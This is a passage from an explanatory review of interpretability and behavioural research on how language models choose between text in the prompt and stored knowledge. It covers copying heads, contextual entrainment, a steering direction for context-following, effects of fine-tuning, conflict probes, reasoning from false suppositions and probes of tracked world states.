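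Changing the sentence that the model completes had a much larger effect. Campregher and colleagues wrote each sentence either in its normal form or as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by". The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the true word.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Heads unchanged | Attention × 5 | Attention × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| Normal | "Consider" | 6.0% | 61.8% | 39.2% |
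| "Consider" | Normal | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |

GPT-2 copied least when the two sentences had different forms. When both used a still longer form, "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by", it gave the true word on only 10 of 10,000 prompts. The falsehood is the same in every version, but a longer match makes the continuation more predictable, so this is what one would expect if the model is continuing a repeated passage.

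Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the second sentence with a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". With its heads unchanged, GPT-2 now gave the true word on 49.8% of prompts, about as often as it had after the intervention on the original prompts. Combining the question with the intervention cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. On about 1,400 prompts the model now gave neither word, so making it less likely to answer "Google" evidently does little to make it answer "Apple".

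The results also depend on the kind of answer, which is another reason to doubt that a head's role is stable across prompts. In GPT-2, the important heads' contributions varied in size depending on whether the answer was a place, a language or an organization, but each head consistently supported either the true word or the false one. In Pythia-6.9B, L24H5 supported the false word when the answer was a location and the true word when it was a language. Its average Δ over all prompts was only 0.03, so a search for heads with a large average effect would miss it.

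The intervention was much less effective in the more recent Llama-3.1-8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found just one head that strongly promoted the false word, L27H20, and no comparably strong head opposing it. Disabling L27H20, or multiplying the relevant attention weights by 5 in the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether more heads share the computation in Llama or whether reading scores from individual components misses part of the computation.

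### Why a copied word need not count as true in the prompt

In the redefinition prompt, as in the Eiffel Tower story, the answer that is correct in the context is also a word the model has just read. Answering "Google" therefore does not show whether a model represents what the prompt makes true or only continues repeated text.

Other experiments show that appearing in a prompt can make a word more probable even when it isn't a correct answer there. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on prompts such as "Greece is located on the continent of", preceded by an unrelated sentence or one random word. Every model gave a higher score to the word that had appeared earlier, even if it was a random word such as "Promotion". Such words usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and appearing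 in the prompt can multiply it by 10 to 100.

True sentences can cause this too. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", "Tokyo" becomes more probable as the capital of China, although the prompt gives no reason for this. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested prompts like this on Llama-3.1-8B with 19 kinds of relation. On 75.5% of the prompts, the irrelevant sentence reduced the right answer's lead over the repeated word by at least half a point, and by an average of 3.86 points across those prompts. Setting 80 heads to zero more than restored the lead. The heads that worked best on average came from a search over all the relations together, which suggests that much of this copying does not depend on the relation.

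*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports a similar effect for whole sentences in 26 models. Sentences that appeared in the prompt became more probable even when they were false, though the effect was smaller in larger models.

Pythia-6.9B, the larger of Ortu and colleagues' two models, also favours some words that the prompt rules out. In Fouilhé and colleagues' negation test, each prompt included a statement that the false city was not the capital, and the model still favoured that city on 23% of prompts.

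Semantic content does affect entrainment. Niu and colleagues found that "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" for the question about Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". So entrainment involves more than word repetition, but it doesn't track what is true in the context, because neither sentence is about Greece.

These results leave open whether a model that copies "Google" also represents Google as the iPhone's developer within the prompt. One test would be to ask for a fact that follows from the redefinition but isn't stated in it, such as the city where the iPhone's developer has its headquarters. The model would answer "Mountain View" if it used the redefinition and "Cupertino" if it used its stored knowledge. Neither city is in the prompt, so the model could not copy the answer, and L10H7 would have no earlier occurrence to suppress.

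## An instruction to follow the text or ignore it

The prompts about capitals and redefined facts didn't specify which answer the user wanted, so neither answer was a mistake. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds an instruction that does. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is London, asks for the capital of France, and includes either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context". The right answer is "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference between the model's activations on them comes from the instruction.

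The models were scored by pair accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. A model that always copies the text or always answers from stored knowledge scores zero. Most items came from a set of false paragraphs covering 23 kinds of relation. One paragraph places Bamako, the capital of Mali, in Peru.

Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 reached a pair accuracy of 85% to 95% after fine-tuning on this task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, also reached about 88% without fine-tuning when the prompt included ten worked examples. Its scores were lower on items that required an extra reasoning step, and much lower on arithmetic problems in which the text redefines a number or part of the sum.

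### Finding the layers where the instruction takes effect

Minder and colleagues reasoned that to solve the task, a model has to get the answer from the text, get the answer from stored knowledge, and choose between them. To find the layers that do the choosing, they ran the model on a donor prompt with an instruction to ignore the text and recorded the output of each layer's attention heads at the last position. They then ran it on a recipient prompt with an instruction to follow the text, and replaced the heads' output in some layers with the output from the donor run. If the answer changed from "London" to "Paris", those layers carried the effect of the instruction.

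A model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible sets of layers, so they searched step by step:

1. They replaced layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on. After each step they translated the residual stream at every layer into word probabilities, and stopped once the donor's answer reached a probability of 0.88 at any layer.
2. They dropped layers from the start of this range for as long as the donor's answer stayed that probable.
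3. If later layers then suppressed the donor's answer, they replaced those layers too, until that answer won at the output.

In the fine-tuned Llama model, replacing layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. These layers seem to carry the choice of source given in the instruction, rather than the answer itself, and later layers seem to use that choice to retrieve the answer. When the donor prompt contained the instruction to follow the text, the text's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. The same search with prompts that differed in their answers, rather than their instructions, found that layer 24 was needed to bring in either answer.

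### One number that switches the source

Minder and colleagues then looked for this record in the residual stream after layer 16. They assumed that it lies along a single direction, a vector u of length 1. The position of a residual vector h along this direction is the number u · h. To copy the donor's position into the recipient and leave everything else alone, they computed

h_new = h_recipient + (u · h_donor − u · h_recipient) u.

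They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted u until this replacement made the donor's answer as probable as possible. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and, instead of taking the position from a donor, set it to a constant, +6 for following the text and −6 for ignoring it. For example, if the model's own position on a prompt is 1, setting it to −6 subtracts 7u from the residual stream.

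On the fine-tuned model, setting this one number gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the model read the instruction and nobody intervened. The same u also worked in models that had never been trained on the task:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning or examples reached 73%, well above its score with the written instruction.
- The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, scored higher than 83% when its prompt included ten examples, and also beat its own score with the written instruction.
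- The base model without examples scored 0%. This only means that it never got both answers right for the same item. Minder and colleagues put it down to the model's lack of training in following instructions.
- On a base model fine-tuned for the task, the intervention worked relatively poorly, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they had found u.

When Yu and colleagues scaled certain heads, answers moved towards the text much more easily than towards stored knowledge, whereas this direction works for both.

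However, the search chose u because it switches answers, so the switching alone doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction. Better evidence comes from runs without intervention, where the model's position along u differs between the two instructions. Across versions of Llama, the size of this difference correlates with pair accuracy at 0.908. Directions found in the same way in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B gave correlations above 0.87. We would expect this if models that do the task well do it by setting their position along the direction.

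Minder and colleagues found that the method generally worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text than when it had to reason from the text. If the text states that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model can copy the 7. If it states only that 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to work out 8/2 = 4. The direction may therefore govern copying from the text more than accepting its claims. The researchers left open how far a model can use the text as a step in its reasoning.

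### When training text leaves the choice open

A direction for choosing a source doesn't explain why a model prefers one source over another when it has no instruction. Training data may well explain the preference, but the possible cues usually agree in ordinary text. The last fact a document states is often also the one it states least often, and what a document says about France usually matches what the model has already learned.

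In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) built an artificial language in which two such cues always agree, and trained small transformers with 26 million weights on it. Translated into English, a document might state five times that Anna lives in Oslo, then once that she lives in Lima, add some statements about other people, and ask where Anna lives. The right answer is the latest value, which is also always the rarest, so a model could make no mistakes by learning to pick either the latest value or the rarest.

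Liao and Liang varied how often the document repeats the old value (3 to 16 times) and how far the question is from the update, which gave 25 combinations. They trained three models on each, from different random starting points, and all 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy. To see which rule a model had learned, they changed all but the first "Oslo" to "Lima". This edit keeps "Lima" as the latest value but makes "Oslo" the rarest. They then measured how often the edit moved the model towards "Oslo", as the rarity rule predicts.

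The result depended heavily on the random start. For one combination, the edit moved the three models towards "Oslo" on 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7% of documents. Someone who had trained only the first model would have confidently drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who had trained only the last. In 13 of the 25 combinations, the three models differed by more than 30 percentage points.

The data did determine when the models learned to look up the answer. Early in training, some of them copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. If the update can be at three distances, this shortcut is right a third of the time, and some models stayed at almost exactly that accuracy for thousands of steps before abruptly switching to finding the right person and attribute. With 12 or more repetitions of the old value, the switch came after about 400 training steps, but with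 three repetitions it took between 4,220 and 6,100 steps on average, depending on the random start.

Liao and Liang drew new values for every document, so the models had no stored answers, and the conflict is between two statements in the same text rather than between context and memory. The models are also tiny, and doubling the length of the training schedule changed some results by as much as 55 points. But the same reasoning should apply to larger models. If following the text and recalling the fact give the same answer on nearly all training documents, those documents do little to determine which one a model will do when the answers differ. This would help explain why models of similar size can differ so much in how often they give the stored answer.

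### What changes when training makes a model follow its text

Developers can also train this preference directly. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, started from one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained it in nine ways of three kinds:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.
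- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a question (eight here), a reward function scores them, and training makes the ones that score above average more probable.

The test used 1,089 CounterFact items that the starting model could answer from memory, each paired with a text that contradicted the fact. Among answers that matched either the text or the original fact, the starting model gave the text's answer 55.8% of the time. The five kinds of GRPO raised this share by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, SFT on conflicting texts by 6.2, and DPO by 8.7. On ConFiQA, which supplied the DPO pairs, DPO raised the share from 58.6% to 96.4%. The methods differed in data and amount of training as well as in objective, so this is not a clean comparison of the three kinds of training.

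The logic of Liao and Liang's experiment partly explains GRPO's weak result. Four of the five versions trained on ordinary questions with accurate texts, where a correct answer usually earns much the same reward whether the model read it or recalled it. But the fifth directly rewarded the text's false answer and gained only 0.8 points. Gupta and Gupta also found that all eight answers received the same score on 61.3% of training questions, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce on those questions.

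To see what training had changed inside the model, they removed each of the starting model's 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most to these conflicts, then did the same for the trained versions. The trained versions' lists shared seven or eight heads with the starting model's, while a similar list for plain recall of facts shared none.

They also computed a direction before any training, by taking the starting model's average residual vector at layer 21 of 28 on prompts where it followed the text and subtracting the average on prompts where it followed its memory. The four trained models they compared had directions almost parallel to this one, with cosines between 0.915 and 0.984 (1 means identical directions). Adding it to the starting model raised the share of prompts on which the model followed the text from 46.7% to 56.9%, which is 35% of the gain from DPO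 on the same items. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

The opposite test is harder to interpret. Subtracting the direction from the DPO model lowered that share to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% after subtracting a random vector. For the SFT model, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. Subtracting the direction left both models below the untrained model's score, so it removed more than training had added. The subtracted vector was also about half as long as a typical residual vector, and the DPO model gave neither answer, or no clear one, more often (41% compared with 27%). This shows that the trained models still depend on the direction, but training may also have added something else that such a strong intervention would have masked.

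Their evidence suggests that DPO and SFT mostly made the model use an existing mechanism more, at least in this small model. Most of the improvement from DPO came in the first fifth of training, while the direction hardly moved. By "pre-existing" they mean present in the instruction-tuned model they started from, so the study doesn't show whether the mechanism came from the original training on text or from instruction tuning. Minder and colleagues' direction worked in the Llama base model as long as the prompt included examples, which suggests that the mechanism came from the original training.

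Which texts a model learns to follow also depends on incidental features of its training pairs. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tracked how a model's use of a text depends on features such as its length and word overlap with the question. SFT produced the same sensitivities in all four models they studied. DPO mostly undid them, but in an 8-billion-weight Llama model it strengthened the sensitivity to word overlap. They attribute the increase to differences between the preferred and rejected answers in that model's DPO data. A model may therefore follow one text and not another for reasons unrelated to whether either is true.

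### Whether a model registers that there is a conflict

A model could register that a text contradicts its stored knowledge without having settled which to follow. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao et al., 2024) examined these two questions separately. It found no sign of a conflict in the residual stream at early layers. It also found that the activations of Llama3-8B were distributed differently depending on whether the model went on to answer from the text or from memory, so its choice was partly predictable before it answered. The follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), trained linear probes to distinguish prompts that contradict the model's memory from prompts that agree with it. The probes worked best in the middle layers.

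Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested whether such a signal is the same across tasks, using questions about capitals and Olympic champions, and Python programming problems. For the programming problems, they let a Llama model write a solution, then asked again with a statement that a function or operator it had used no longer existed. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, still used the removed function or operator in 82.6% of its programs. It also gave the real capital on 99.1% of prompts with a plain false sentence, but followed the false text about Olympic champions 76.7% of the time, presumably because it knew those facts less well.

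They trained a probe at each layer and tested it on new prompts of the same kind. On the questions, accuracy in the 8-billion-weight model rose from 66% at the first layer to over 99% at the last. About two thirds of those prompts contained a false statement, so the first layer's accuracy is no better than the roughly 67% a probe would score by always answering "conflict". On the code prompts, accuracy reached 98% by the sixth layer. But much of this accuracy may come from wording, since a probe could learn to recognise how the conflict statements are phrased.

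The better test is to train a probe on the questions and apply it to the code. Accuracy was close to 50% at most layers, with a peak of 80.65% at layer 20 of the largest model. Bae and colleagues conclude that larger models begin to represent conflict in a general way. The evidence is thin, because the peak is the best of 76 layers across three models. But accuracy may understate what transfers. Many layers scored exactly 50.00%, which is what a probe gets on a balanced set by giving every prompt the same label. The direction could still separate the two kinds of code prompt with a different cutoff. In the 3-billion-weight model, one layer scored 28.4%, which is as far from chance as 71.6% and suggests that the probe's direction had the opposite meaning on code.

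Bae and colleagues had little success steering the model. They shifted the residual stream along the probe's direction by the average difference between prompts with and without a conflict. When the probe was trained on the questions and the task was code, this changed the source of the answer in 12.6% of cases in the largest model, and the best result on any task was 23.1%. Minder and colleagues did far better with a direction that separates an instruction to follow the text from an instruction to ignore it. This is unsurprising if the two directions represent different things, because information that there is a conflict doesn't determine which source the model should follow.

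### Which source to use and which claim is true

To solve Minder and colleagues' task, a model needs to represent which source to answer from, but not necessarily which of the two claims is true. Like a memory head, it could produce "London" or "Paris" without marking either as correct.

Their data cannot fully separate the two possibilities, because every text in the task is false. Following the text always means giving a false answer, and ignoring it always means giving a true one. The direction u could therefore encode which source to use, or whether to answer truthfully. Adding texts that are true would separate them:

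| Text | Instruction | Source to use | True answer? | Conflict with memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is London | follow | text | no | yes |
| The capital of France is London | ignore | memory | yes | yes |
| The capital of France is Paris | follow | text | yes | no |
| The capital of France is Paris | ignore | memory | yes | no |

Minder and colleagues used only the first two rows. In the last two, the answer is "Paris" under either instruction, so one would have to look at the model's position along u instead. That position should still differ between the two instructions if u encodes the source, but be the same if u encodes truthfulness. Gupta and Gupta's direction has the same ambiguity, since it comes from prompts with false texts.

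The conflict probes raise a different difficulty. In these experiments a text that contradicts the model's memory is nearly always false, so a probe for conflict is also a probe for false statements in the prompt. But a statement can contradict memory without being false when the prompt asks for something other than the facts. Some of Bae and colleagues' programming prompts opened with "You are working in a language that is like Python, except" and then stated the change. A programmer would have no reason to doubt the statement, although it contradicts what she knows about Python. Bae and colleagues chose this opening or one of two others at random and reported results by the kind of change rather than by opening, so it's unclear whether the probes respond differently to a supposition and to a false claim about real Python.

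## Reasoning from a false supposition

Unlike the prompts about false capitals and the redefined iPhone, the question "If the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, in which country would it be?" has an answer that a model can't copy from the prompt. To reason its way to "Italy", a model has to do three things:

1. Override the stored fact that the tower is in Paris and use the supposed location.
2. Keep the stored fact that Rome is in Italy, which the supposition leaves alone.
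3. Combine the two.

The model may also have to override facts that the prompt doesn't mention. "The Eiffel Tower is in France" is common enough that a model could have stored it separately, rather than inferring it from the location of Paris. A simple choice between the prompt and memory, like the one Minder and colleagues' direction controls, isn't enough, because the answer needs one fact from each.

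If a model is told to suppose that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and is asked which country the tower is in, the answer "France" suggests that it ignored the supposition, and "Rome" that it copied the city from it. "Italy" is correct but doesn't prove that the model reasoned, since it could have named the country that most often appears with "Rome". A good check is to keep the supposition and ask about something else, such as which country the Louvre is in. A model that relies on association would still answer "Italy" instead of "France".

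A two-hop question links two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. In the tower question, the supposition changes the bridge entity from Paris to Rome.

Two-hop questions can be difficult even when nothing is false. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models answering without written steps failed completely at combining made-up facts they had learned through fine-tuning. They had some success when both facts were in the prompt or in the same training document. A supposition mixes these conditions, with one fact in the prompt and the other in the weights. Some tests of counterfactual reasoning avoid this by putting everything a model needs in the prompt. *CRiT-QA* (2026), for example, replaces the whole chain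 of facts behind a question, along with the supporting evidence.

### Passages that only suppose something

To reason from a supposition, a model first has to distinguish the supposition from a statement of fact. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. For each of 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, they wrote three one-sentence passages. One gave the real answer (women's rights), one gave a false answer (immigrants' rights), and one replaced Wollstonecraft with an invented people, the Zogloxians. The models had to answer with words from the passage, or "None" if it didn't contain the answer.

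Every model did almost perfectly on the real and invented passages. On the false ones, both versions of GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. (The score, F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of an accepted answer.) LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 with the other prompt did practically as well on the false passages as on the others, so they seemed able to follow a text that contradicted their stored knowledge.

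Basmov and colleagues then rewrote the passages so that they no longer stated the fact. The Zogloxians now "might have" fought for women's rights, or would have done so "if they were part of a progressive society". The question was still "What did the Zogloxians fight for?", so the right answer was "None". Most models handled plain negation, but all of them did much worse on modal verbs such as "might" and on conditionals. The researchers reviewed ChatGPT's errors on the invented passages and found that in 94.64% of them it had answered as if the qualifying words weren't there.

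Stored knowledge again affected the models, even those that had seemed immune to it. All the models did worse when the qualified statement was true in reality than when it concerned an invented people. Most did better when it was false in reality, but apparently because a conflict with stored knowledge makes these models more likely to answer "None", which happened to be correct. Sometimes they answered from memory instead. Given "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", a model named the euro, which the passage doesn't mention. Such answers made up 22% of the errors on passages that contradicted stored knowledge. Telling the models to rely only on the text helped, as did asking them to check their answers against it, but the gap between plain and hypothetical passages remained.

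The test has a weakness, because its format allowed only words from the passage or "None", and a helpful reader might well answer "possibly women's rights" to the question about the Zogloxians. The test also had no questions about what would follow if the supposition were true. The models are old, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

### Supposed causes in GPT-4o and GPT-5

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, asked models to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes/no question about causes. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking), which writes out its reasoning before answering, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written explanations. The table gives approximate accuracies; guessing would score 50%.

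| The assumption | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with stored knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| adds something new | Rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | about 90% |
| contradicts stored knowledge | Rain causes deserts to expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% | slightly higher |
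| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain cause flooding? | high, and near perfect for GPT-5 | higher than GPT-4o without fine-tuning |

The models could use their stored knowledge when an assumption agreed with it, and they mostly ignored irrelevant assumptions. But they did no better than chance when an assumption contradicted that knowledge. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step didn't solve this, and neither did GPT-5's built-in reasoning. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training models for factual accuracy makes them less likely to accept a false premise.

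The questions themselves may explain some of the failure. In the cactus example, the intended reasoning is that rain expands deserts and deserts suit cacti, so rain promotes cactus growth. But excessive rain also drowns cacti, and it might still do so if it expanded deserts. On the nearest-world account, "no" is a defensible answer. The researchers also had a language model generate the chains of events, prompting it to invent effects opposite to the real ones, such as cancer leading to a longer life. It is often unclear what else would change in such a world.

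Questions about cities and countries are much less ambiguous. Yamin and colleagues use one to introduce the problem ("If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?"), but the accuracies in the table come only from the causal questions, so they don't show that GPT-5 would get the tower question wrong.

### A synthetic world with known facts

To rule out the effects of factuality training, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts. The facts form a graph of entities connected by relations. An atomic fact is a single connection, like "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and an inferred fact combines two of them, like "the Eiffel Tower is in the country of France". They trained the models on every atomic fact and some of the inferred ones until the models could work out inferred facts that weren't in the training data.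 The models could therefore do ordinary two-hop reasoning before they were given any suppositions.

They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of three kinds of question, all beginning with a false premise. The table illustrates each kind with the researchers' real-world equivalent, and shows what a model would answer if it copied the premise or ignored it.

| Question | Right answer | Copying the premise | Ignoring the premise |
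|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris? | Spanish | Spain | French |
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Italy | France |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada | France |

Neither shortcut answers all three questions correctly. In the Spanish question, as in the one about a tower in Rome, the premise changes the first step and the model has to recall the second. The Italian question is harder in one respect, because the model has to recall that the tower is in Paris before it can connect the premise to the question. But it is the only one of the three that a model can answer by copying.

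Early in fine-tuning, the models learned this shortcut of repeating the entity in the premise, which gave high accuracy on questions like the Italian one. With further training, accuracy fell on one of the two kinds of question where the premise matters, though the paper is inconsistent about which. Accuracy never became high on questions with irrelevant premises, even though they made up a third of the training set. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models could combine a premise with stored facts but could not learn when the premise applied.

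The damage is clearest with irrelevant premises. The model could work out that kind of answer before fine-tuning, so the training made it worse at using its stored knowledge. In the causal experiment, fine-tuning also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on irrelevant assumptions. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose, so the damage isn't inevitable.

Fine-tuning on any new task can make a network forget what it learned earlier. To check for this, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a task that changed only the format, where the model had to write out the steps from the first entity to the last using true facts. The model quickly reached 100%. The difficulty therefore seems to come from having to override some facts and not others.

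Including false-premise questions in the original training worked much better. Accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three kinds, and the models learned faster when a special token marked those questions. The token works rather like framing. However, Yamin and colleagues caution that such training can harm performance on factual tasks.

After fine-tuning, the small models relied too much on the premise. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the opposite problem and did worst when a premise contradicted facts they had learned. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to factuality training, which the small models did not have. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two experiments also differ in model size, training data and type of question.

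### Whether reasoning models still fail

GPT-5's result on the causal questions is the most direct evidence that the failure persists in reasoning models, though OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and later models may do better. Other recent studies test only part of the problem. They ask a model whether a conclusion follows from false premises, so the model has to set its stored knowledge aside but doesn't have to combine any of it with the premises.

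Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, gave such arguments to 11 models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and a smaller model trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Across six datasets, the models accepted valid arguments 72% of the time when the conclusion agreed with their stored knowledge and 58% of the time when it contradicted that knowledge. Negation widened the gap to more than 30 percentage points for some forms of argument, but adding steps to the argument did not widen it. The averages are rough because the researchers relied on the models to judge which conclusions were true on four of the datasets. On one of those four, about 15 conclusions conflicted with stored knowledge for each one that agreed.

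The gap fell from 14 points to 7 when the model was asked first whether the conclusion was factually correct and then, in a separate message, whether it followed. Asking both questions in one message didn't help. So stating the real fact first seems to help a model reason without relying on that fact. o3-mini needed this help less than most models. On one set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises about categories), its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 93.2%, while GPT-4o's rose from 86.8% to 99.7%.

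The strongest models now seem to reason well even when logic conflicts with common knowledge. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms where the two agreed and on syllogisms where they didn't. The difference in accuracy was under 2 points for the top models and up to 46.9 points for the weakest.

Reasoning models also make assumptions of their own. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analysed written chains of reasoning and found 161 proofs by contradiction, in which a model assumes something to refute it, and 2,514 cases where a model worked through alternatives by assuming one at a time. These cases show that the models can carry an assumption forward, but no user was asking them to accept something that contradicted their stored knowledge.

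A model that can reason from assumptions may still treat a question as not requiring it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether "The Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies "If the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece". The model recalled that the tower is in Paris, noted that the "if" part was false, and treated the question as one of formal logic, where an "if" sentence with a false "if" part is automatically true, so it didn't need to consider what else would be true if the tower were in London. The sentence is also true on the nearest-world account, but for a different reason, which is that moving the tower wouldn't change where Socrates was born.

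### What researchers have measured inside models

Basmov and colleagues, Yamin and colleagues, and Joishy and colleagues measured only behaviour. Even in the experiment on the synthetic graph, where Yamin and colleagues controlled what the models learned, they recorded only accuracy. Terms such as "override" and "retrieve" therefore describe what a right answer requires, and these studies don't show that any part of the network overrides or retrieves anything.

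Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside models using 1,280 syllogisms. In one, the premises are that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and the conclusion is that some dogs are cats. The conclusion follows from the premises but is false in the world. The distinction between validity and plausibility is close to the one between contextual truth and world truth, although "follows from the premises" is narrower than "holds in a story", where real facts also count.

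They measured how much the truth of a conclusion affected ten models' judgements of validity. When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, it accepted 97.3% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 60.9% of those with false ones. The effect was smaller for invalid arguments, where the model rejected 97.1% of those with false conclusions and 90.8% of those with true ones. They call the average of these two differences the content effect, and here it was 0.213. Letting the model reason step by step reduced it to 0.014.

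The internal measurement used two directions in the residual stream at the last position before the answer. The validity direction is the average activation when the model labels an argument valid, minus the average when it labels one invalid. The plausibility direction is the same difference for single statements that the model labels true or false. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction had much lower cosines, between −0.17 and 0.13, with directions for two unrelated tasks. Adding the plausibility direction in some of the later layers reversed most judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction reversed most judgements of plausibility.

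The overlap may partly reflect the method. "Valid" and "true" are both approving answers, and at the last position a model is about to give one of them, so the two directions could share a component for approval. Using the model's own answers could also make the directions more alike. If a model tends to call arguments valid when their conclusions are true, the average for "valid" will include more arguments with true conclusions. But this bias can't explain all of the overlap, which was about the same after step-by-step reasoning, when the content effect had almost disappeared.

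World truth and validity therefore seem to overlap only partly inside these models. Adding a vector for the difference between the two tasks reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests that truth and validity are at least partly separable. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. If so, this is another case of two cues that usually appear together in ordinary text.

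Since syllogisms contain all the premises they need, these measurements don't show how a model combines a supposed fact with a stored one. A test could use two prompts, one supposing that the tower is in Rome and the other that it is in Madrid. An experimenter would copy activations from the Madrid run into the Rome run, one layer at a time, and record which copies changed the answer from "Italy" to "Spain". If copying a representation of the city changed the answer before the model had worked out the country, this would be evidence that the model uses the supposed city to look up a stored fact.

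## How a model stores the facts of a described world

Supposing that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome changes one fact about a famous building, whereas a novel or news report can introduce dozens of facts about people and things that weren't in the model's training data, such as who lives where and what is in which drawer. The model might keep a description of the situation, called a world state, and update it with every sentence. Or it might store only what each sentence adds and work out an answer when asked a question.

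### Beakers and rooms

Early evidence favoured the running description. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5, two transformers with an encoder that reads a passage and a decoder that writes the continuation. Some passages listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Others came from text adventure games in which a player handles objects in rooms. After training the models to continue such texts, the researchers froze the encoder and fitted linear probes to its vectors. The probe for a beaker was trained to predict its contents after all the instructions, using only the vectors for the words that first described it.

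With T5, the probes recovered the whole state correctly for 14.3% of the beaker passages and 53.8% of the games. These figures are low, but assuming that nothing had changed since the opening description gave 0% and 9.7%, and probing a network with random weights gave at most 0.4% and 11.3%. The evidence looks weaker for individual beakers, where the probe was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the no-change assumption and 64.9% for the random network.

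Li and colleagues then edited the represented state. They wrote two passages with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other the second. In the encoder's vectors for the first passage, they replaced those describing the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second passage. The combined vectors, which no text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited passages.

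The beaker experiments did not show whether a model's wrong continuations come from a wrong representation of the state. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions instead of with probes and found less evidence of a world state. It concluded that the models either don't capture the state or don't use it.

### Tags that tie a person to a place

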